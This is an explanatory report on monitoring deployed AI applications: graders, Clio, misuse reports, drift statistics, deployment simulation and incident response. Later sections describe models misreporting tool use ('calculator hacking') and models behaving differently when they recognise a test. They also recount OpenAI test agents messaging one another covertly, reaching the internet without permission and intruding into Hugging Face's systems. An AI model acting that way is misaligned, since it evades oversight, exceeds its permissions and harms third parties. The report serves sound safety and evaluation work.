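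Staff reports have other biases. The retailer's service staff know the returns policy and can recognise a false promise at once, but they mostly see conversations that the assistant has handed over, which are harder than average. They may report a bizarre answer but ignore a routine error that they correct ten times a day. They may also keep quiet if a colleague built the assistant or if nothing happened after their last report. A short reporting form and a reply explaining what changed would reduce some of these biases.

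Complaints can also help the retailer estimate what its screen misses. Suppose customers and staff report 20 conversations that turn out to be unsafe, and the screen had flagged 12 of them. If the screen is just as likely to flag unsafe conversations that nobody reports, it catches about 60 per cent of all unsafe conversations, far below the 95 per cent in the example. But obvious cases are probably more likely to be both reported and flagged, so the true figure may be lower. Twenty cases are also too few for a precise estimate.

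### Checking the graders

To check an automated grader, the retailer needs conversations that people have already labelled. Two returns specialists could read the same sample separately, without seeing the grader's labels, and apply a written definition of an unsafe answer. If they often disagree, the definition needs revising before it can be used to judge the grader. Once they have settled their differences, the retailer should count the grader's misses and false alarms separately, because a grader that never raised an alarm would label 99.99 per cent of the million conversations correctly while missing every unsafe answer.

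False alarms are much easier to check for than misses. After the fast screen has flagged 95 unsafe conversations, five more remain among the roughly 995,000 it did not flag. A random sample of 10,000 of these has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing one. The retailer therefore has to add past failures, invented cases and conversations that scored just below the threshold. These show how well the grader handles the kinds of failure they represent, but not how many failures of other kinds get through.

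A grader can also do badly in live use after doing well on its test examples. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests performed poorly on long ones. A probe that averages its score over the whole text can overlook one harmful passage in a long document, so the team designed versions that give more weight to the highest-scoring part. These versions did better on long requests, but they also needed varied training examples. Even then, they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their requests to get past them. The team used separate prompts for training, for setting thresholds and for the final test, and made the final test differ from the training examples. The retailer can do something similar by training on spring's conversations and testing on those from the Christmas rush.

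### Clio and the privacy trade-off

Screens and graders check for harms that somebody has already defined. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find other patterns in its users' conversations without staff reading them all.

Clio uses a model to summarise aspects of each conversation, such as its topic, while leaving out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings. A model writes a title and description for each group, and Clio arranges the groups under broader headings that analysts can browse. In one test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio matched 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about 49 dollars.

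After the summaries are written, Clio drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the group descriptions and removes any with private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. They could not offer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, because it is difficult to apply to free text. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies the extraction of private information from such summaries.

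These protections also remove detail that an investigator may need. If twelve of the retailer's customers report that the same glass shelf has shattered, a minimum group size of 50 would hide all twelve reports. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it therefore switches off the minimum size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The privacy of users whose conversations enter a safety investigation then depends mainly on Anthropic's rules about who may see which data.

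In one such investigation, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated operation and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. Clio is poorly suited to finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues treat its groups as leads and do not automatically ban anyone based on them.

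They also compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a model that rated conversations for signs of concern. Averaged over each group of conversations, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The differences showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons, as well as CVs, probably because CVs contain so much personal information. The classifiers had also flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in one group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. However, the comparison treated the model's ratings as correct without having people label the same conversations, so it could not reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers shared.

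Anthropic used Clio again in misuse investigations it reported in March 2025, combining it with classifiers and hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries. For a 2026 analysis, Anthropic summarised the activity of each of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over the previous year. It then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover the risky behaviour it had found. Summaries of individual accounts contain much more detail than Clio's anonymous groups, but they give account holders less privacy.

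### What developers' misuse reports show

Developers publish reports on some of the misuse they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including espionage, fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams and covert influence campaigns. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), one scam run from Cambodia targeted Indonesian men, and OpenAI estimated that it might be defrauding hundreds of people a month. These reports are good evidence that monitoring finds some serious misuse.

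Such case reports are much weaker evidence about how well the screening software works. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says its cases come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. A partner's tip might lead to an account that every classifier had failed to flag. Unless a developer states how each case came to light, readers can't tell how many the software found by itself.

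The developer also chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Only one involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. Better safeguards might explain this, but so might fewer users or undetected misuse.

Even a complete list would cover only the part of an operation that used one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and may involve several AI models. Infobae describes a Chinese influence operation that used DeepSeek and Qwen as well as ChatGPT. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operators came back to have it improve their progress reports. OpenAI could see those reports but not what the operators asked the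 other models to do.

OpenAI also saw only part of two Russian operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake research institute with its own website. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* adds that the website's content did not come from OpenAI's models. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned another Russian group, which ran a supposed think tank in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it create campaign material. OpenAI might have noticed little if the operators had written those reports themselves.

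Totals are also hard to interpret. OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the same body in the second half of 2025. These figures do not show which company misses more, because the companies have different products and numbers of users, and the periods differ.

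Measuring how many unsafe cases monitoring misses requires knowing about cases it did not find. A developer can send prepared unsafe requests through its live service and count how many the monitoring flags, or let outsiders do so. CCDH's outside test found a gap in how OpenAI replies to user reports but did not test whether the company's screening had detected the conversations.

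## Re-testing a live application and detecting change

If complaints about refunds double in January, the furniture retailer's assistant may have got worse, or more people may be returning Christmas presents. The retailer cannot tell which from screening alone. If it asks the assistant the same questions every month, it can see whether the answers have changed, regardless of what customers are asking. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift, a change over time in a system's behaviour or inputs, among the difficulties of monitoring. They do not specify how often an organisation should check.

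### Building a test set for one application

A test set for one application starts with the jobs the application is supposed to do. A returns specialist writes questions about refunds, delivery dates and assembly, and notes what a correct answer must contain and which policy document supports it. Every confirmed failure, such as the false promise to collect a wardrobe for free, becomes a new case. The retailer then adds a random sample of recent conversations, with names and addresses removed, because customers ask questions the specialist would not think of.

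The retailer should report the results for these groups separately. Past failures are harder than average, so if the assistant fails 10 per cent of them, it isn't necessarily failing one customer in ten. Only the random sample can estimate the failure rate among customers. The retailer should replace that sample regularly to reflect what customers currently ask, but keep the other cases the same so that staff can compare answers over time. Engineers may also rewrite the assistant's instructions until every familiar case passes, which raises the score without making the assistant better at anything else. Keeping a few dozen cases hidden from the engineers would expose this.

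The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's communications and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with a larger number of unusual cases where the risk is higher. The prompts should cover novices and experts, and both malicious and harmless users. IMDA suggests running a small selection of the original tests at scheduled checks and repeating the same tests after a significant change. Complaints may also show that the test set needs new topics.

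Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Benchmarks cost little to run, and IMDA recommends some of them for common risks such as hateful content. But a benchmark of general knowledge contains no question about the retailer's returns policy, and people who write a public test for data leaks don't know which customer records the assistant can open. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), warns that a model with a strong benchmark score may still fail once it is connected to a deployer's own data, filters and search functions.

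An application can give a correct answer even when part of it is faulty. The assistant might retrieve the wrong document but still give the right refund period, because that document happens to agree with the correct one this month. IMDA therefore recommends testing parts of the application as well as its final answers. The retailer could check which document the search function returned, or switch off a filter and see how the results change.

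### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the assistant passes all of its tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small

IMDA's suggested sample sizes are large enough to find common faults but too small to rule out rare ones. If 50 tests all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. If 3,000 tests all pass, it could still be as high as one in 1,000, or ten failures a week for a retailer with 10,000 weekly conversations.

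If a failure occurs on 0.01 per cent of prompts, it takes about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A guest article in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts give only a 63 per cent chance, because 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63. IMDA repeats the mistaken figure in a footnote to its guidelines.

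Asking 200 questions fifteen times each gives a good estimate of how the assistant handles those questions, but little information about how it handles questions outside the set. The 3,000 answers are therefore not equivalent to 3,000 independent tests.

Detecting a change takes more data than many people expect. Suppose 1 per cent of the assistant's answers were wrong last quarter and the retailer wants to notice if the rate rises to 2 per cent. It draws a fresh random sample each quarter, accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. That second figure is the test's power. The number of cases needed in each quarter is approximately:

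n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. The value 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent false-alarm level, and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, the retailer needs about 2,300 cases per quarter. At three minutes each, that is 115 hours of reading. Detecting a rise from 1 to 5 per cent would require only about 280 cases.

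With a fixed test set, the retailer can detect some changes using fewer cases, because it compares two answers to the same question and differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. But that comparison covers only the questions in the set.

### Repeated looks and the cumulative-sum chart

A retailer that tests every week has many chances to raise a false alarm. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in twenty independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Checking twenty unrelated measures in a single week has the same effect. The retailer could require stronger evidence each time, but then it would miss more real changes.

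A cumulative-sum chart, often called a CUSUM chart, adds up small excesses over several weeks instead of judging each week alone. Its formula is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Sₜ is the score after week t, and xₜ is the number of failures that week. The allowance k is usually set between the normal number of failures and the number that would cause concern. The score never falls below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot hide a later problem. When the score reaches a chosen limit h, staff investigate.

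Suppose specialists read 200 randomly chosen conversations a week. They expect about two failures at the usual 1 per cent rate and four if the rate doubles, so they set k at 3 and h at 6. In this invented run, the rate doubles after week 4:

| Week | Failures in 200 conversations | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 3, raised to zero | 0 |
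| 4 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 + 3 − 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 + 4 − 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 + 6 − 3 | 6: investigate |

Six failures in one week would be weak evidence by themselves, because a week with six or more would occur about once a year even if the failure rate stayed at 1 per cent. The score reaches the limit because the previous weeks were also slightly bad. With these settings, the chart would give a false alarm about once every eight years on average at that steady rate.

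After the error rate doubles, the score takes about six weeks on average to reach the limit. In that time the assistant would hold 60,000 conversations and get about 1,200 of them wrong, 600 more than usual. A lower limit would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms. The chart therefore suits slow changes in ordinary errors, while a leaked address should lead to an investigation the first time it happens.

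The retailer also needs a reliable baseline. If it guesses that 1 per cent of answers are normally wrong and the true figure is 1.5 per cent, the chart will raise frequent false alarms. It should restart the chart after changing its definition of a failure or its automated grader, since a new grader makes different errors.

### Studies of changing model services

A worse test result may come from the model service rather than anything the retailer did. In an early study of this possibility, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks. In one task, they asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

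The details suggest that GPT-4's score fell because the June version called almost every number composite (not prime), rather than because it had lost mathematical ability. It gave that answer for 98.7 per cent of the numbers. Half of the numbers were composite, so a program that always gave that answer would score 50 per cent. The same habit would have scored close to zero on a test made up entirely of primes and close to 100 per cent on one made up entirely of composites. Chen and colleagues cite critics who had made similar findings.

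The June version had also largely stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, GPT-4 scored 59.6 per cent in March and 51.0 per cent in June, a much smaller fall. For a deployer, a change in how a model follows instructions can do as much damage as a loss of ability, but rewriting the prompt may be enough to fix it.

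Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions, so their study shows what a customer might notice when moving from one to the other, but not whether either version changed in between. *ChatLog* (2023) instead recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and some of them every day. According to Chen and colleagues, it found mostly small shifts, of less than 5 per cent, on common benchmarks. The models have long been replaced, but both designs remain useful. A retailer can compare versions before it switches and sample continuously afterwards.

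Average scores can also stay the same while the answers change. A two-sample test compares the answers themselves. The retailer sends the same prompts to a reference copy of the model and to the service it pays for, collects many answers from each, and measures how different the two collections are. To see whether chance could explain the difference, it can mix all the answers, split them at random many times, and check how often a random split produces a difference at least as large.

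*Model Equality Testing* (2024) developed tests of this kind for customers who can see only a service's answers. Its dataset contains one million answers from five models, including watermarked versions and quantised ones, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, one provider's supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from those of the official models. A second method, which tries to identify a model from its typical responses, gave broadly similar results.

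A difference does not show which service is better or whether anyone meant to deceive. A pass proves even less, as *Real Money, Fake Models* acknowledges, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A retailer that uses a closed model has no independent copy to compare with. It can instead store several hundred answers from launch day and compare later answers with those, which would detect a later change but not a fault already present at launch.

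### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

A service can get worse even if nobody changes the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the hardware and software that ran its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 by mistake to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August.

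About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some customers got repeated poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misdirected requests peaked at only 0.18 per cent of all requests.

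The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting caused some models to produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious errors in code. The third affected how the software picked each next word. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that the software sometimes failed to consider the most probable word, and had added a workaround. In late August it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, even for a prompt that had worked the time before.

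Anthropic tested for problems by running benchmarks and safety evaluations, having engineers make spot checks, and releasing new versions to small groups first. Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Nobody immediately connected the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change.

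The first fault was hard to detect partly because it sent only 0.8 per cent of requests to the wrong servers. A test of 200 independent requests would have had a 20 per cent chance of missing the fault entirely. Otherwise, the test would probably have encountered it only once or twice, and the answers might still have passed.

As with GPT-4o's flattery, users supplied much of the evidence. Reports began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual complaints and opened its investigation only late that month. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September. Anthropic said it had since developed evaluations that could better distinguish working from broken versions, and would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters. A retailer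 can do something similar by sending its test questions through the same route as customers' questions, at different times of day and in separate conversations.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The limit of 3/n applies when the tester only counts passes and failures. A tester who knows how close each question came to producing a failure can learn more from the same number of questions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to estimate risks that may appear only after a model has answered far more requests than anyone could test.

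Jones and colleagues study each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will show an unwanted behaviour in response to it. The chance that the model invents a refund term might be close to zero for nearly all of the retailer's questions, but one in 500 for an oddly worded one about a damaged, discounted sofa bought as a gift. As the number of questions grows, so does the chance of including an even riskier one. They found that the largest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of questions, so they could extend the trend to many more questions.

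Their forecasts predicted unwanted behaviours, such as help with dangerous chemistry, across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of questions, so a test with 1,000 questions could inform a forecast for a million. A simple count can't support a forecast nearly that large, but the tester must name the behaviour beforehand, and the live questions must resemble the sample. A forecast based on spring's questions could fail in December, or after somebody publishes a trick for getting refunds. The retailer would also need to ask each risky question many times, unless it could get the probabilities directly from the model.

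A forecast of the failure rate does not give the retailer examples of the failure. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour in the same proportions as the model would produce them. Its target behaviours include profanity and sudden changes of language, which are similar to the stray Thai characters in Claude's answers. The benchmark measures how realistic and varied the examples are and what resources are needed to generate them. None of the earlier training methods it tested did better than a simple baseline, which generates many answers, keeps those that show the behaviour and trains the model further on them. When the behaviour is very rare, the baseline has to generate many answers before it finds any to keep.

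### Tests built from live conversations

OpenAI has tried to predict failures by replaying real conversations with an unreleased model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls this method deployment simulation. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. The team then runs an automated search for new kinds of bad behaviour and uses graders to count the known kinds. After release, it applies the same graders to live use and compares the results with the forecast.

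The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. For comparison, OpenAI used a collection of difficult prompts that had provoked bad behaviour before. In 13 cases, the live rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

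Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised its forecasts before looking at the live results, although it had updated the method after the model's release. Over all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Many rates had barely moved, which favours that assumption. When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

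The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and think better engineering could reduce them. The automated search did find calculator hacking when they replayed the earlier release of GPT-5.1, in which it first appeared. However, they already knew about the problem, so this is only modest evidence that the search would find an unknown one.

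Before an update, a retailer could use the same method by replaying last month's conversations up to a customer's latest message, generating the new version's reply and comparing it with the old one. It would need a simulated order system so that the new version could not pay real refunds during the test. In a separate study of coding agents used inside OpenAI, another model simulated the tools. At first, when a model was shown a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one in only 11.6 per cent of cases. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce, when the simulating model had access to the original session, the matching code and past tool results, among other aids.

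Outsiders usually have no recent private conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. WildChat still gives outside researchers a rough guide to ordinary chat. The main ChatGPT data left out business customers and anyone reaching a model through OpenAI's programming interface, so the results may not carry over to a furniture shop's application.

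Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues recommend separate tests for such failures, because ordinary traffic contains too few of the situations that cause them.

### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in live use. If it is more careful when it recognises a test, 3,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves when it is being careful, but may be weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

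Recent models are very good at telling tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.12 per cent of simulated ones. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seem to explain much of this. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or seeking help with homework.

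A model that can correctly say whether it is being evaluated when asked may not consider the question unprompted. In tests for scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated in 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use and 0.007 per cent in simulated use. These figures do not include any awareness that the model did not put into words.

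At least one model showed more awareness of being tested as its training progressed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about research with OpenAI, reports that the share of tests in which the model showed this awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late stage of a single training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, add that such awareness has already influenced the results of tests for harmful aims. A developer might therefore credit its safety training for good behaviour that appears mainly during tests.

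Deliberate concealment is a lesser worry for the retailer. An assistant that invents a refund term has probably made an ordinary error, and recognising a test would not tell it the correct policy. Recognition matters more when the test checks whether the assistant will break a rule it knows, such as by revealing an address to a persuasive stranger. The retailer can make such tests less obvious by embedding them in copies of real conversations, including the spelling mistakes and order numbers. Replayed conversations are the best available option here, since GPT-5.2 judged them to be tests about as often as it did real conversations.

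### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Few deployers have staff who can do all this. In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired deployers of generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or intended for live use, and the tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed it. The tests had to examine the technical performance of the whole application, so checking only the model or the paperwork did not qualify.

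Seventeen deployers and 16 testing firms took part. About half of them were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States. Twelve applications served staff of the deployers or their clients, and five served outside users. The applications included a virtual concierge at Changi Airport, a hospital tool for summarising medical reports and a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities. In 12 cases, a person checked or acted on the output within the normal workflow.

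Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, a risk 15 of them wanted to address. Which errors counted as serious depended on the application. At Changi General Hospital, a summary that left out the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report could be useless even if the rest was correct. At the airport, testers also measured how often the assistant refused questions it should have answered. For the Malaysian chatbot, the tester wrote prompts about local religious and racial sensitivities that a general benchmark might miss.

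Finding suitable test data was the most common obstacle, reported by 13 of the 17 projects. Only five used standard benchmarks, while ten simulated unusual situations and nine used test data specific to the application. Most ran a few hundred cases, although two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which a medium-sized retailer could probably manage. But even if none of a few hundred cases failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 per cent by the 3/n rule.

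The hospital project shows the value of testing an application's intermediate steps. The testing firm, Softserve, first compared the finished summaries and recommendations with an expert's. It then checked whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports, and ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see what the recommendation should have been. If the final advice was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. The two extra checks used ordinary code rather than another model's judgement.

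AI Verify Foundation drew four recommendations from the pilot: test what matters in the particular setting, expect to create test data, examine intermediate steps, and use models as graders only with care and human calibration. These lessons from practice are sensible, but they do not show that outside testing made the applications safer, because the organisers chose not to see the test results. Readers therefore cannot learn how many faults the testers found or missed, or whether the deployers fixed them. Some testers were also reluctant to disclose their methods, which makes their work hard to compare.

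The pilot led to a permanent programme. According to the OECD, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox opened on 7 July 2025 and continues to match deployers with testers. Siew (2025) reported in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* that the sandbox also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and risks such as data leaks and prompt injection. Prompt injection is the use of hidden or misleading instructions to take control of an application. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* gives a total of 30 applications from 14 sectors since February 2025.

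Participants had asked for common standards and accreditation of testers, and Singapore is now pursuing both. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The planned certification of testing firms could help a retailer that cannot judge a tester's skill. To make the certificate meaningful, Singapore could give each firm an application with known faults and count how many the firm finds.

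## From a warning sign to a shared incident report

A failed test or an odd complaint is a warning sign that the furniture retailer still has to explain. Suppose a customer writes that the assistant gave her a stranger's address when she asked about her own delivery. The retailer has to find out whether that happened and, if it did, stop it from happening again and tell the stranger.

### Handling an incident in order

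Staff first confirm the report. They open the transcript, look up whose address it contains and search the log for similar conversations. If they ask the assistant the same question and get a harmless answer, they shouldn't close the case, because a generative model can answer differently each time.

They then contain the problem without waiting for an explanation. The retailer can cut the assistant's connection to the delivery records within minutes and let it keep answering questions about sofas.

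An engineer preserves the evidence before anyone repairs anything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* distinguishes technical context, such as what users and AI agents did and which permissions changed, from organisational context, such as the documented safeguards and who approved a change. The retailer needs copies of both. A repair can overwrite the settings that caused the fault, and a supplier that deletes its logs after 30 days will keep deleting them during the investigation.

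An investigation usually finds several causes, and each needs its own fix. For example, a new version of the search function may have matched orders by surname alone. That would explain the leak, but not why the release tests missed it or why an earlier complaint went unread for four days.

The retailer should notify the stranger before it knows all this, so that she can be wary of unexpected callers. It should also tell the supplier of the search function, whose other customers may have the same fault. In some cases it should tell an authority too, since laws such as the EU AI Act set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Correcting the fault includes compensating customers for any loss. The returns specialist then adds the failure to the test set, along with variations such as two customers on the same street. If she added only the original question, a repair that fixed only that question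 would pass.

### Time to detect, contain and notify

Three measures describe how quickly an organisation handled an incident:

- **Time to detect** runs from the start of the unsafe behaviour until someone at the responsible organisation recognises it.
- **Time to contain** runs from that recognition until the behaviour stops.
- **Time to notify** runs from the same recognition until the organisation tells the people or firms affected.

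Suppose the faulty search function goes live on 2 March. A complaint arrives on 5 March. A member of staff reads it on 9 March and disconnects the delivery records that afternoon. The retailer writes to the affected customers on 12 March. The retailer therefore takes seven days to detect the leak, less than a day to contain it and three days to notify customers. A customer whose address leaked on the first day waits ten days to hear about it. The complaint was unread for four of those days, so the retailer should also record when the first signal arrived.

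Organisations must agree on what the dates mean before they can compare these times. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's start, end and detection dates without formally defining them. The end could be the day the retailer repaired the software or the day customers stopped suffering harm. A reporter may also not know a date exactly. One existing classification scheme lets people mark a detail as known or potential.

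Average detection times can mislead too, because they include only the incidents an organisation has found. A firm that misses every slow, hidden fault may report a short average. If it then improves its monitoring and discovers a leak from last year, the average rises.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure how well they could attack computer systems, and they were not serving customers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

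The first warning signs appeared while the research model was still in training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server on 12 May, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI observed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents took down the server, and the security team opened an incident the next day. But the leaders who handled it didn't know that agents were using the server to exchange messages. They had the server repaired and rebuilt, and the cyber evaluations resumed.

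The July response went wrong at two of the steps above. The people confirming the problem did not know what another team had seen five weeks earlier, so they treated it as an ordinary security fault. Rebuilding the server also erased the agents' messages before those leaders understood them.

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that one of OpenAI's servers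 had appeared in its investigation. In this case, preserved evidence let the two companies work out that they were investigating the same event.

The times depend heavily on which event starts the clock:

| What the clock measures | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observation by OpenAI staff to the alert | Late May | 19 July | About seven weeks |
| Intrusion to OpenAI's alert | 11 July | 19 July | Eight days |
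| Intrusion to OpenAI's link with Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| OpenAI's alert to the reported shutdown of the research models | 19 July | 23 July | Four days |
| OpenAI's alert to the shutdown of a version it had overlooked | 19 July | 29 July | Ten days |
| OpenAI's link with Hugging Face to its public statement | 20 July | 21 July | One day |

OpenAI was therefore slow to understand what had happened, but notified Hugging Face quickly once it did. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, counts the ten days from the intrusion, as Hugging Face would.

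Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public notice of 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the team's alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The State of California, which later sued OpenAI, says the attack lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These rounded figures suggest that Hugging Face detected the intrusion within about half a day of its start.

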